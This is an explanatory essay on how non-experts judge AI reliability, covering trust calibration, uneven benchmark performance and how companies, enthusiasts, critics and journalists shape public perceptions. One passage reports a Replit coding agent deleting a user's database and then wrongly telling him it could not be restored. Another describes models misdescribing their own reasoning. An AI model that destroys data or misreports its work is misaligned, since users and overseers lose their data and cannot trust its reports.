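# How non-experts judge the reliability of AI when their sources take sides

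## What it means to trust AI the right amount

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and interpret pictures. The systems do some of this work almost without error and some of it badly, and the difference can be hard to see because wrong answers are usually as fluent as right ones. To use them well, people need to know how often the systems are right on each kind of task. Few can measure this, so most rely on their own experience and on the accounts of companies, enthusiasts, critics and journalists, who disagree with one another and often gain something if the public believes them. Research on how non-experts judge AI under these conditions draws on engineering psychology, the study of persuasion and the philosophy of testimony.

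### Reliability, trust and reliance

The reliability of an AI system is how often it gets a given kind of task right, so "AI is reliable" means little without naming the system and the task. Engineers usually measure more than this frequency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four tests from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it signals when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. Users can work around failures they can foresee, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish a system that fails on particular, foreseeable tasks from one that fails just as often at random.

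The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the machine do the job or acting on its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

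Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. "Undertrust" is a clearer word for the second, since a person can expect too little of a machine without being suspicious of it. Both cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

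Chatbots have made it harder to use words like "trust" consistently. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that people who say they trust an AI system may mean that it performs well, that it is honest or well-meaning, or simply that they use it. They separate performance trust, which concerns ability, from moral trust, which concerns ethics and sincerity, and note that a system can earn one without the other. They also separate actual trustworthiness, which engineers can build into a system, from perceived trustworthiness, which is an impression people form from whatever cues they have. That impression may not match how the system was built. For instance, studies disagree on whether making a system's workings easier to interpret raises trust in it.

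Here too, people's stated trust differs from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. A survey answer about trust is therefore weak evidence of how the respondent uses a chatbot's output.

Some philosophers object to talk of "trusting" AI. They argue that trust requires a trustee with motives, such as good will or a sense of obligation, and that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as things to trust. Participants in one study found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd. The dispute matters little for the question of reliability, because performance trust, the expectation that a system will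 get a task right, doesn't require the system to have motives.

Everett and colleagues would replace the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" People's answers do vary with the task. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that trust in the chatbot was highest for coding and summarising and lowest for entertainment and generating citations. However, much of the research doesn't specify the kind of AI or the task. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that 99 dealt with AI in general, and that authors often used "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

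### Why an average is not enough

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability on each task. Expectations can be right on average but wrong for every task. Suppose someone uses one system to summarise reports and to supply references, and expects it to be right 80% of the time at each. In fact it is right 98% of the time on summaries and 62% of the time on references. If the person uses it equally for both, its average is 80%, as expected, but they underestimate its reliability on summaries by 18 points and overestimate it on references by the same amount.

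Trusting summaries too little does not make up for trusting references too much, because people act on one answer at a time. Suppose an AI produces 100 summaries with about 2 errors and 100 references with about 38. A user who has time to check 100 answers and thinks the two tasks are equally risky will split the checks evenly and catch about 20 of the 40 errors. A user who has the same belief about the average error rate, but also knows the rate for each task, would use all 100 checks on the references and catch about 38.

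Lee and See have two terms for what went wrong. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the machine as a whole, and the trust of the person in the example has none. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who expected 82% on summaries and 78% on references would rank the two tasks correctly but with very poor resolution, because their trust would differ by only 4 points when performance differs by 36.

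Averages can also mislead because they depend on the mix of tasks. If four in five of the person's requests were for references, the system would be right only about 69% of the time for that person, whatever its published score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Gans (2026), builds a theory on this point and illustrates it with a bridge. Half the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous, so the average span is 5 metres. But a walker covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average the walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate 6 metres and cannot see the spans should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Someone who can see them can use the short ones and avoid the rest. Knowing where a system works is therefore useful even when the system would be too risky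 to use without that knowledge.

Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly across all areas, including those where the AI is weak. People who mostly ask common questions, which the training data cover well, would do better than Gans's model predicts. Even so, a benchmark average reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks, which differs from a user's.

### What a chatbot is, and why its reliability shifts

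A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a language model, a computer program trained to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Training on a very large body of text, followed by further rounds of practice and correction, sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. The model generates each reply from those weights and the text it is given, which includes the question and the conversation so far. The company may also add web search, tools for calculating or running code, and saved notes about the user that are included in later conversations. An answer may therefore rest on training, a web page the product just fetched or a saved note, and the user cannot always tell which.

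AI models are unevenly reliable, in ways that do not match human intuition. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 short problems that most people can solve, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the problems into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row, for a total of sixteen right answers. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the estimate was 97.5% for the mathematical and algorithmic families and 69.9% for the visual ones. Part of the shortfall arises because small error rates compound over sixteen answers. On a single try, the same model was right 95.6% of the time across the whole test.

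People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Someone who assumes that a system able to do hard mathematics can also count the keys on a ring is applying a rule that works for people but not for these models. The figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model got wrong while they were building the test. They also tested the models without search or other tools, so a finished product may do better.

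Researchers largely don't know why the gaps fall where they do. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes the pattern as easy to observe but hard to explain, because researchers seldom know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large system or whether the system carries them out.

The gaps also change over time. Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, within about four months in the second half of 2026. From the first to the second, single-try accuracy on the test by Kelly and colleagues rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and the share of families with sixteen right answers in a row rose from about half to nearly three quarters. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in a machine's capability over time. Someone who relies on an accurate account of what chatbots got wrong a year ago may now trust them too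 little.

Careful research is especially likely to be out of date because it is slow. In the health-related publications that *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined, the median AI model was 14.2 months old when the results appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the typical evaluation tested models weaker than the best then available, and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader of such an abstract may mistake a measurement of a particular past system for a finding about AI today. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cautions that age alone does not make a finding obsolete, since an old study may still be right about a mechanism, and that a three-week-old benchmark can mislead if its report omits which product was tested and how.

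### Why people have to take others' word for it

Non-experts cannot easily measure a chatbot's reliability by testing it themselves, because a useful test takes many questions and they often cannot grade the answers. A system that is right 98% of the time will answer twenty questions without an error about two times in three, and one that is right 95% of the time will do so more than one time in three. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore hardly distinguish the two systems, and they cover only one kind of task. By comparison, Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model. People also often consult a chatbot because they do not know the law, language or medicine in question, so they cannot grade its reply. Nobody can grade some answers at the time, such as a forecast or advice on a decision taken only once.

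So people depend on testimony, as they do for most of what they believe. The classic defence of doing so is the philosopher Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig considers a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a belief, is not competent to do it, and cannot assess, or perhaps even understand, the expert's evidence. He argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reason to think that the expert has good reason to hold it. He also argues that a rational layperson will usually defer, and that one who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Consulting a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layperson then depends on the second expert too.

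Hardwig allows exceptions, and two of them fit the public argument about AI fairly well. First, laypeople may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert whose interest in the outcome biases their testimony. Hardwig observes that this objection matters more coming from laypeople than from the expert's peers, who can test the argument on its merits and will discover the bias. Second, when even the best experts disagree, he concedes, a layperson has no rational method for picking a side and must either suspend belief or settle the question on some other basis. Suspending belief is hard for someone who has to decide this afternoon whether to send a letter a chatbot drafted.

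### Who does the explaining

An explainer is any person or organization from whom the public learns what AI can and cannot do. Four groups do most of the explaining. AI companies build and sell the systems and publish many of the test results. Enthusiasts, including investors, consultants and keen users, show others what the systems can do and urge them to adopt AI. Critics, including academics, campaigners and people whose livelihoods AI affects, draw attention to its errors and harms. Journalists choose from what the other three groups say and pass it on to people who will never read a technical report.

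A partisan explainer has a commercial, professional, ideological or social stake in how people see AI. "Partisan" here means committed to a side in the argument about AI. It refers to political parties only where data show that party loyalty affects what people believe about the technology. A partisan explainer can still be honest. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, which sells some of the models they tested, and they used a Google model to grade the answers. Even so, an OpenAI model ranked first in their test.

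## What AI companies, enthusiasts and critics tell the public

AI companies, enthusiasts and critics seldom need to lie to give the public a distorted picture of AI. Most of the distortion comes from what each group chooses to show. A company can quote a real test score, an enthusiast can post a real success and a critic can post a real blunder. Someone who hears from only one of them may still expect far too much or far too little of the technology.

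### What companies publish

AI companies earn more when people think well of their systems, and they also need investors, staff and tolerable regulation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Companies reach the public directly through launch announcements, advertisements, executives' essays and the chatbot itself, and indirectly through journalists, who use them as sources.

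AI companies rely on benchmarks in launch announcements, and they choose which ones to show and what to compare the results with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced that figure to a comparison with February test takers, many of whom had failed the previous July. Martínez estimated that the model scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among people who had passed, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but a percentile still depends on the comparison group.

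Users also can't tell from a percentage improvement how often a model makes errors, which they need to know when deciding whether to check an answer. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that answers from its new model GPT-5 were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than answers from the older GPT-4o. The corresponding error rate was in the system card, a technical document that companies publish alongside a model. On questions typical of real use, with web search switched on, 11.6% of GPT-5's ordinary answers, or about one in nine, contained at least one major factual error. The figure was 4.8% when the model worked through a problem before answering.

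System cards contain some of the least flattering evidence companies publish. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that two new models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated (produced plausible but false answers) on 33% and 48% of questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for an older model, o1. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York law already require the largest developers to publish such cards. Few users will read them, though, since some run to more than a hundred pages.

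ChatGPT has long carried a line near the text box warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI's terms of use go further and tell people not to treat its output as their sole source of truth. Yet at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The warning may affect how people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't help them tell which tasks it does well and which it does badly, because the same words appear under every answer.

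Companies tend to leave out the benchmarks they did badly on and the error rate on a particular customer's tasks. But they test their systems more than anyone else does, and people who dismiss their claims about capability as hype will often be wrong. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

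### A regulator's case

Some advertising goes beyond careful selection of evidence. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, announced a case against Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing in which the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, little better than chance.

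Workado told customers that the tool's developers had trained it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Workado's claim about the tool's accuracy might have been defensible for academic writing, but it was badly wrong for text in general.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. The order forbids the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence and requires it to tell customers about the case. This protects future buyers but does little for a teacher who had already accused a student based on the advertised figure.

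### Chatbots as a source about themselves

Many people find out what a chatbot can do by asking it. A language model produces a description of itself in the same way as any other text, so it doesn't necessarily have better information about itself than an outsider has. Its training data were mostly written before it existed, so they describe older systems. The company selling the chatbot can add facts about it to the conversation and also trains the model in how to talk about itself, so the chatbot's answers partly reflect what the company tells the public about its product.

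In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks and then had them try. Every model was overconfident, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete and which they would fail, so a chatbot's doubt about a particular request is worth some attention. On longer, multi-step tasks, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they worked.

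A chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models internally added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Its training data are full of such explanations, and it had evidently learned to give them without learning to report on its own workings.

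Errors of this kind can have practical consequences. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. The agent told him that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and it did. A user who believed the agent's claim about its own limits would have given up on recoverable data.

### Enthusiasts and the posts that spread

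Enthusiasts have more varied stakes. Investors and consultants profit when others adopt AI. Influencers need views, and people who sell courses need customers who think they are missing out. Many have no money at stake, but enjoy the technology and gain standing in an online community by showing what they have done with it.

Enthusiasts mostly offer demonstrations, which they post on Reddit, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. Even honest demonstrations can mislead, because people choose which results to post. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to build a phone app from one sentence, and it works for 100 of them. If one in five of the successful users posts the result, and one in fifty of the others posts about the failure, there will be 20 successes online and 18 failures. A system that fails nine times in ten will look as if it works about half the time. Votes and recommendation software then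 promote the more striking posts, so the posts most people see are probably even less representative. Clips also rarely show the earlier attempts or the hour of repairs before the recording.

*Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes* (Haensch et al., 2023) analysed the 100 most popular English-language TikTok videos with the ChatGPT hashtag, which together had over 250 million views. Most promoted the chatbot for tasks such as writing essays or code, and many discussed how to get its output past AI detectors. The study found no videos about ChatGPT's tendency to produce nonsense or falsehoods, though it often did so at the time. The videos date from February 2023, and coverage of errors has grown since.

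Attention also shapes communities that care about something other than accuracy. In *"My Boyfriend is AI"*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied the top-ranked posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. Pictures of members with their AI partners and discussions of ChatGPT drew the most engagement, and members often reported benefits such as feeling less lonely. People whose AI companions bored or upset them had less reason to join or stay. The forum can show a visitor that such relationships are possible and that some people value them, but not how they usually turn out.

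Course sellers have made some of the clearest false promises. In September 2024, as part of its Operation AI Comply cases, the FTC sued Ecommerce Empire Builders, which sold training programmes for almost $2,000 and ready-made online shops for tens of thousands. Its marketing urged customers to use AI to start a million-dollar business. According to the FTC, the company had no evidence for its earnings claims, and buyers complained that their shops made little or no money. A federal court temporarily halted the scheme.

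Most enthusiasts have nothing to do with schemes like that. They are often the first to find out what a new system can do, because keen users test it within hours of its release, long before academic evaluations appear. They also share their prompts so that others can try them. Their results can show that a system is able to do something, but a viewer can't tell how often it works without knowing how many attempts there were.

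### Critics who say it fails and critics who say it is dangerous

Critics have stakes too. Some are authors, artists and translators who expect AI to take their work. Academics may have built their reputations on a sceptical position, and campaign groups need donors and public attention. Critics publish books, newsletters, magazine essays and open letters, and they collect AI's failures much as enthusiasts collect its successes. If a chatbot answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and users post one in ten of its errors but only one in a thousand of its correct answers, readers will see about two errors for every correct answer.

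One group of critics thinks AI works worse than its makers claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a collection of unrelated technologies. They describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. Their account of how hype attracts money helps readers judge the claims companies make at product launches. Their description of the machines is harder to reconcile with current performance, such as the best models' near-perfect scores on Kelly and colleagues' mathematical problems. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) similarly argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" present one real feature of the systems as if it were the whole.

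The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) separates software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, from software that generates text and images. They think predictive software seldom works as its sellers promise, and that generative software is useful but oversold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, as electricity did. A reader who remembers only the title "AI Snake Oil" may think they dismiss AI much more broadly than they do.

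Critics of this sort have sometimes overstated a failure. In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that AI models' accuracy on a set of puzzles fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain difficulty. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow". But some of the harder puzzles had no solution. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a published reply that one puzzle asked for six or more pairs of travellers to cross a river in a boat that holds three, which is impossible under the puzzle's rules, and that the researchers had counted this as a failure by the models. The models also failed some puzzles that do have solutions, including short ones, so the weakness was real, but the evidence for a total collapse was weaker than the headlines suggested.

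A different group of critics thinks AI is dangerous because it works so well. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a 2025 book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up the position on machines much more capable than people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, regards even the more careful companies' precautions as "woefully inadequate". People in this camp follow new capabilities closely and took rapid progress seriously when many others did not. They spend less time on the ordinary reliability of current products. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems in practice for today's systems, but a casual listener is unlikely to remember the concession.

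Critics who say AI fails and critics who say it is dangerous distrust it in different ways, though a layperson may hear both as saying "do not trust it". In Everett and colleagues' terms, critics who say AI fails deny performance trust. Those who say it is dangerous may grant a good deal of performance trust but doubt that anyone can control the system or that its makers are behaving responsibly. For someone using AI to summarise a contract, the first warning is a reason to check the summary, while the second is mainly about what more powerful systems might do and is no reason to think the summary is wrong.

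Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, faults Anthropic for concentrating on possible future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary chatbot errors. The report containing her criticism also lists cases in which criminals had used Claude for fraud and to steal government data. Those crimes did harm because Claude was good enough to help, whereas chatbot errors do harm when the system fails at its task.

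Surveys can also blur the distinction between concern about AI and distrust of it. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The article takes this to mean that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. But the question was about concern, and 71% of the same respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over two decades, so they presumably think it can do at least some of the work.

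### The 2026 dispute over company warnings

The division between companies and critics became less clear in the autumn of 2026, when company leaders began publicly calling for limits on their own technology. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He acknowledged that earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain). Altman agreed within hours. At the end of the month, the main companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

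*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to govern the overall pace. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

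Other companies made similar appeals on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, responded by calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that an audit costs about the same whether a company earns billions or almost nothing, so large laboratories can afford it but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Sacks had already replied to the first essay in September, telling the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports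 in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted liability for defective products to discipline the industry, with no system of government approval. In an interview with CBS News that month, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Between the two essays, people who take the danger seriously attacked Anthropic. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the center's supporting charges: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors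 as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, and their interests conflict. Soares signed, as did Marcus, who has spent years arguing that language models are unreliable, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The head of the Authors Guild, whose members compete with AI for work, also signed, as did a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Signers who agree that Anthropic is untrustworthy may still disagree about whether Claude is any good.

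### Candour or self-promotion

People who see the warnings as self-promotion suspect several motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, treats them as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour makes the same argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and adds that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Lennard (2026) focuses on that distraction in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centres and military uses. Sacks alleges another motive, regulatory capture. The timing has also raised suspicion, with Scientific American noting that an earlier Anthropic proposal came just days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares.

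*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. Alexander argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Alexander also points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei, for example, was working on AI risks by 2016, well before founding Anthropic.

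These are good reasons to think that the fear is sincere, and they count heavily against the idea that companies invented it to sell software. They count less against the charge of regulatory capture, because someone can believe in a danger for years and still favour the remedy that costs competitors most.

Both sides can cite details of Amodei's plan. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei asks that states remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the September proposals would make every company adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf and Sacks both think the plans serve Anthropic, but Sacks wants no approval regime, while Karpf wants government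 to enforce tougher rules without letting the industry write them.

People can also judge whether the warnings are sincere by what the company has given up to act on them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and disclosed that it had recently put off releases and delayed training its next model for six weeks. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation. That suggests the warnings put the company at some risk, though companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

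Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf doubts that anyone can read the essays neutrally. He expects readers who already think Amodei is responsible to see responsible leadership in them, and those who think Amodei is a huckster to see more salesmanship.

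## How the news media report on AI

Few people read Amodei's essays or OpenAI's system cards. Most hear about them from journalists, who are usually not trying to promote or discredit AI. Their reports can still give readers a slanted idea of how well it works, because newsrooms favour certain events and sources and need headlines that attract attention.

### What counts as news

Reporters have nothing to write about when a chatbot summarises a million documents correctly. They therefore tend to cover AI when a company has something to announce, such as a new product, or when something has gone wrong, such as a lawyer filing a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented. Readers don't learn from either kind of story how often the system gets a task right.

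Conflict also attracts news coverage. The argument between Amodei and Sacks over regulation was easy to report because well-known people disagreed in public, whereas an error rate deep in a system card gives reporters no public dispute to cover.

In the 2010s, companies supplied most of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets and found that journalists often amplified companies' claims about the value of their products. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry, according to the study's press release (Oxford Martin School, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018). Journalists rarely asked whether a product that used AI was the best solution to the problem. The outlets' politics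 showed mainly in their choice of topics, with right-leaning outlets stressing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressing ethics and discrimination.

### Whom reporters call

Industry supplied 33% of the sources in that UK coverage and universities 17%, but many of the academics also had ties to industry. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 in the US. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 65% of the mentions, though they had 18% of the academic citations. More than half of the academics had no mentions.

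Several technology journalists at tabloids and online-only outlets told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet regular traffic targets. On tight deadlines, reporters went back to people who had given them quick, interesting quotes before, and some admitted to reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' stories. Some said they regularly wrote articles from press releases, while others strongly denied it. Company publicity probably explains part of the imbalance toward sources with industry ties. But companies also hire academics who are already prominent, so some may have been in the news before they had any such ties.

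News articles that quote people with a stake in an AI product tend to be more positive about AI. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the product being discussed. They counted both company staff and university researchers describing their own systems as having a stake.

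Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 46% of those that also quoted others, and 12% of those that quoted only outsiders or nobody. This doesn't prove that the sources set the tone. A reporter writing a short item about a new product may see no need to call a critic, while one investigating a failure will look for outsiders from the start.

About a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties still focused mainly on downsides, because the journalists added their own objections. The share was 38% at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

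Extravagant promises about AI were rare in all three newspapers, and were usually a sentence or two from someone developing the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common. More than half of the articles described AI that worked well, and more than half described its technical shortcomings. Some did both, reporting that a system was good at one task and bad at another. Readers need this information to trust a system the right amount.

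*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) attributes the excitement over ChatGPT to prominent industry figures and a media frenzy acting together, so industry influence continued after chatbots became a mass product in 2022.

### Coverage in North America and elsewhere

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), an international comparison, suggests the opposite. It covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000, included for comparison, came from the same keyword search but were mainly about something else. The study used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state each article's moral in a sentence, reduce the moral to a few keywords and label the article positive, negative or neutral.

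By this measure, 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other three regions. The North American morals used words such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" unusually often, and words such as "progress" and "cooperation" unusually rarely. But an even larger share of the North American comparison articles was negative, at 40.8%, compared with 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere. North American journalists seem to be negative about AI because they are negative about most things.

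Piper and Pearman tested this explanation by looking at cautionary morals, which they identified by keywords such as risk, safety, privacy and responsibility. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have one. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for whether articles were positive, negative or neutral, and stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects general negativity in North American news, though tone does not account for all of it.

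One difficulty with this conclusion is that Piper and Pearman asked the language models how each story represented AI, rather than what tone the article had as a whole. It is unclear what the answer means for an article that barely mentions AI, and the keyword search even picked up stories about Air India because of its initials. The adjustment, which compares only articles with the same tone, also removes some of the concern that the comparison was meant to detect, because an article that warns readers about AI will usually be negative about AI. The study's evidence that North American coverage is more cautious is therefore stronger than its evidence for the reason.

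The language models' readings are also open to question. Human raters checked a sample of 100 articles and found the keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of GPT-4o's answers and 82% of Gemini's, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. The study also covers only 12 outlets. The state-run *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post* represent China, and four large newspapers represent North America. People who get their news from television, local papers or Chinese-language sites may see quite different coverage.

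A University of Manchester researcher and colleagues also found newspaper coverage of AI more critical than earlier accounts had assumed, according to the university's *Less hype, more drama*. They examined coverage from 2020 to 2023 in leading newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil.

### How coverage can be both promotional and gloomy

The findings on industry influence and on North American negativity are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Piper and Pearman compared newspapers across regions, while Vicsek and colleagues compared articles within three US newspapers that are also in Piper and Pearman's sample. The *New York Times* can be more negative about AI than *China Daily* and still run a more positive story than usual when the only person quoted is from the industry. Even in North America, about two thirds of the articles on AI were neutral or positive.

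The tone of coverage also varies by subject. In the North American articles, Piper and Pearman found that it was most negative in stories about politics and also leaned negative in those about law, media and entertainment. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. Two people who read different pages of the same newspaper could form opposite impressions of AI. Timing may also explain part of the difference between the two samples, since they overlap by only six months and the arrival of ChatGPT changed what there was to report.

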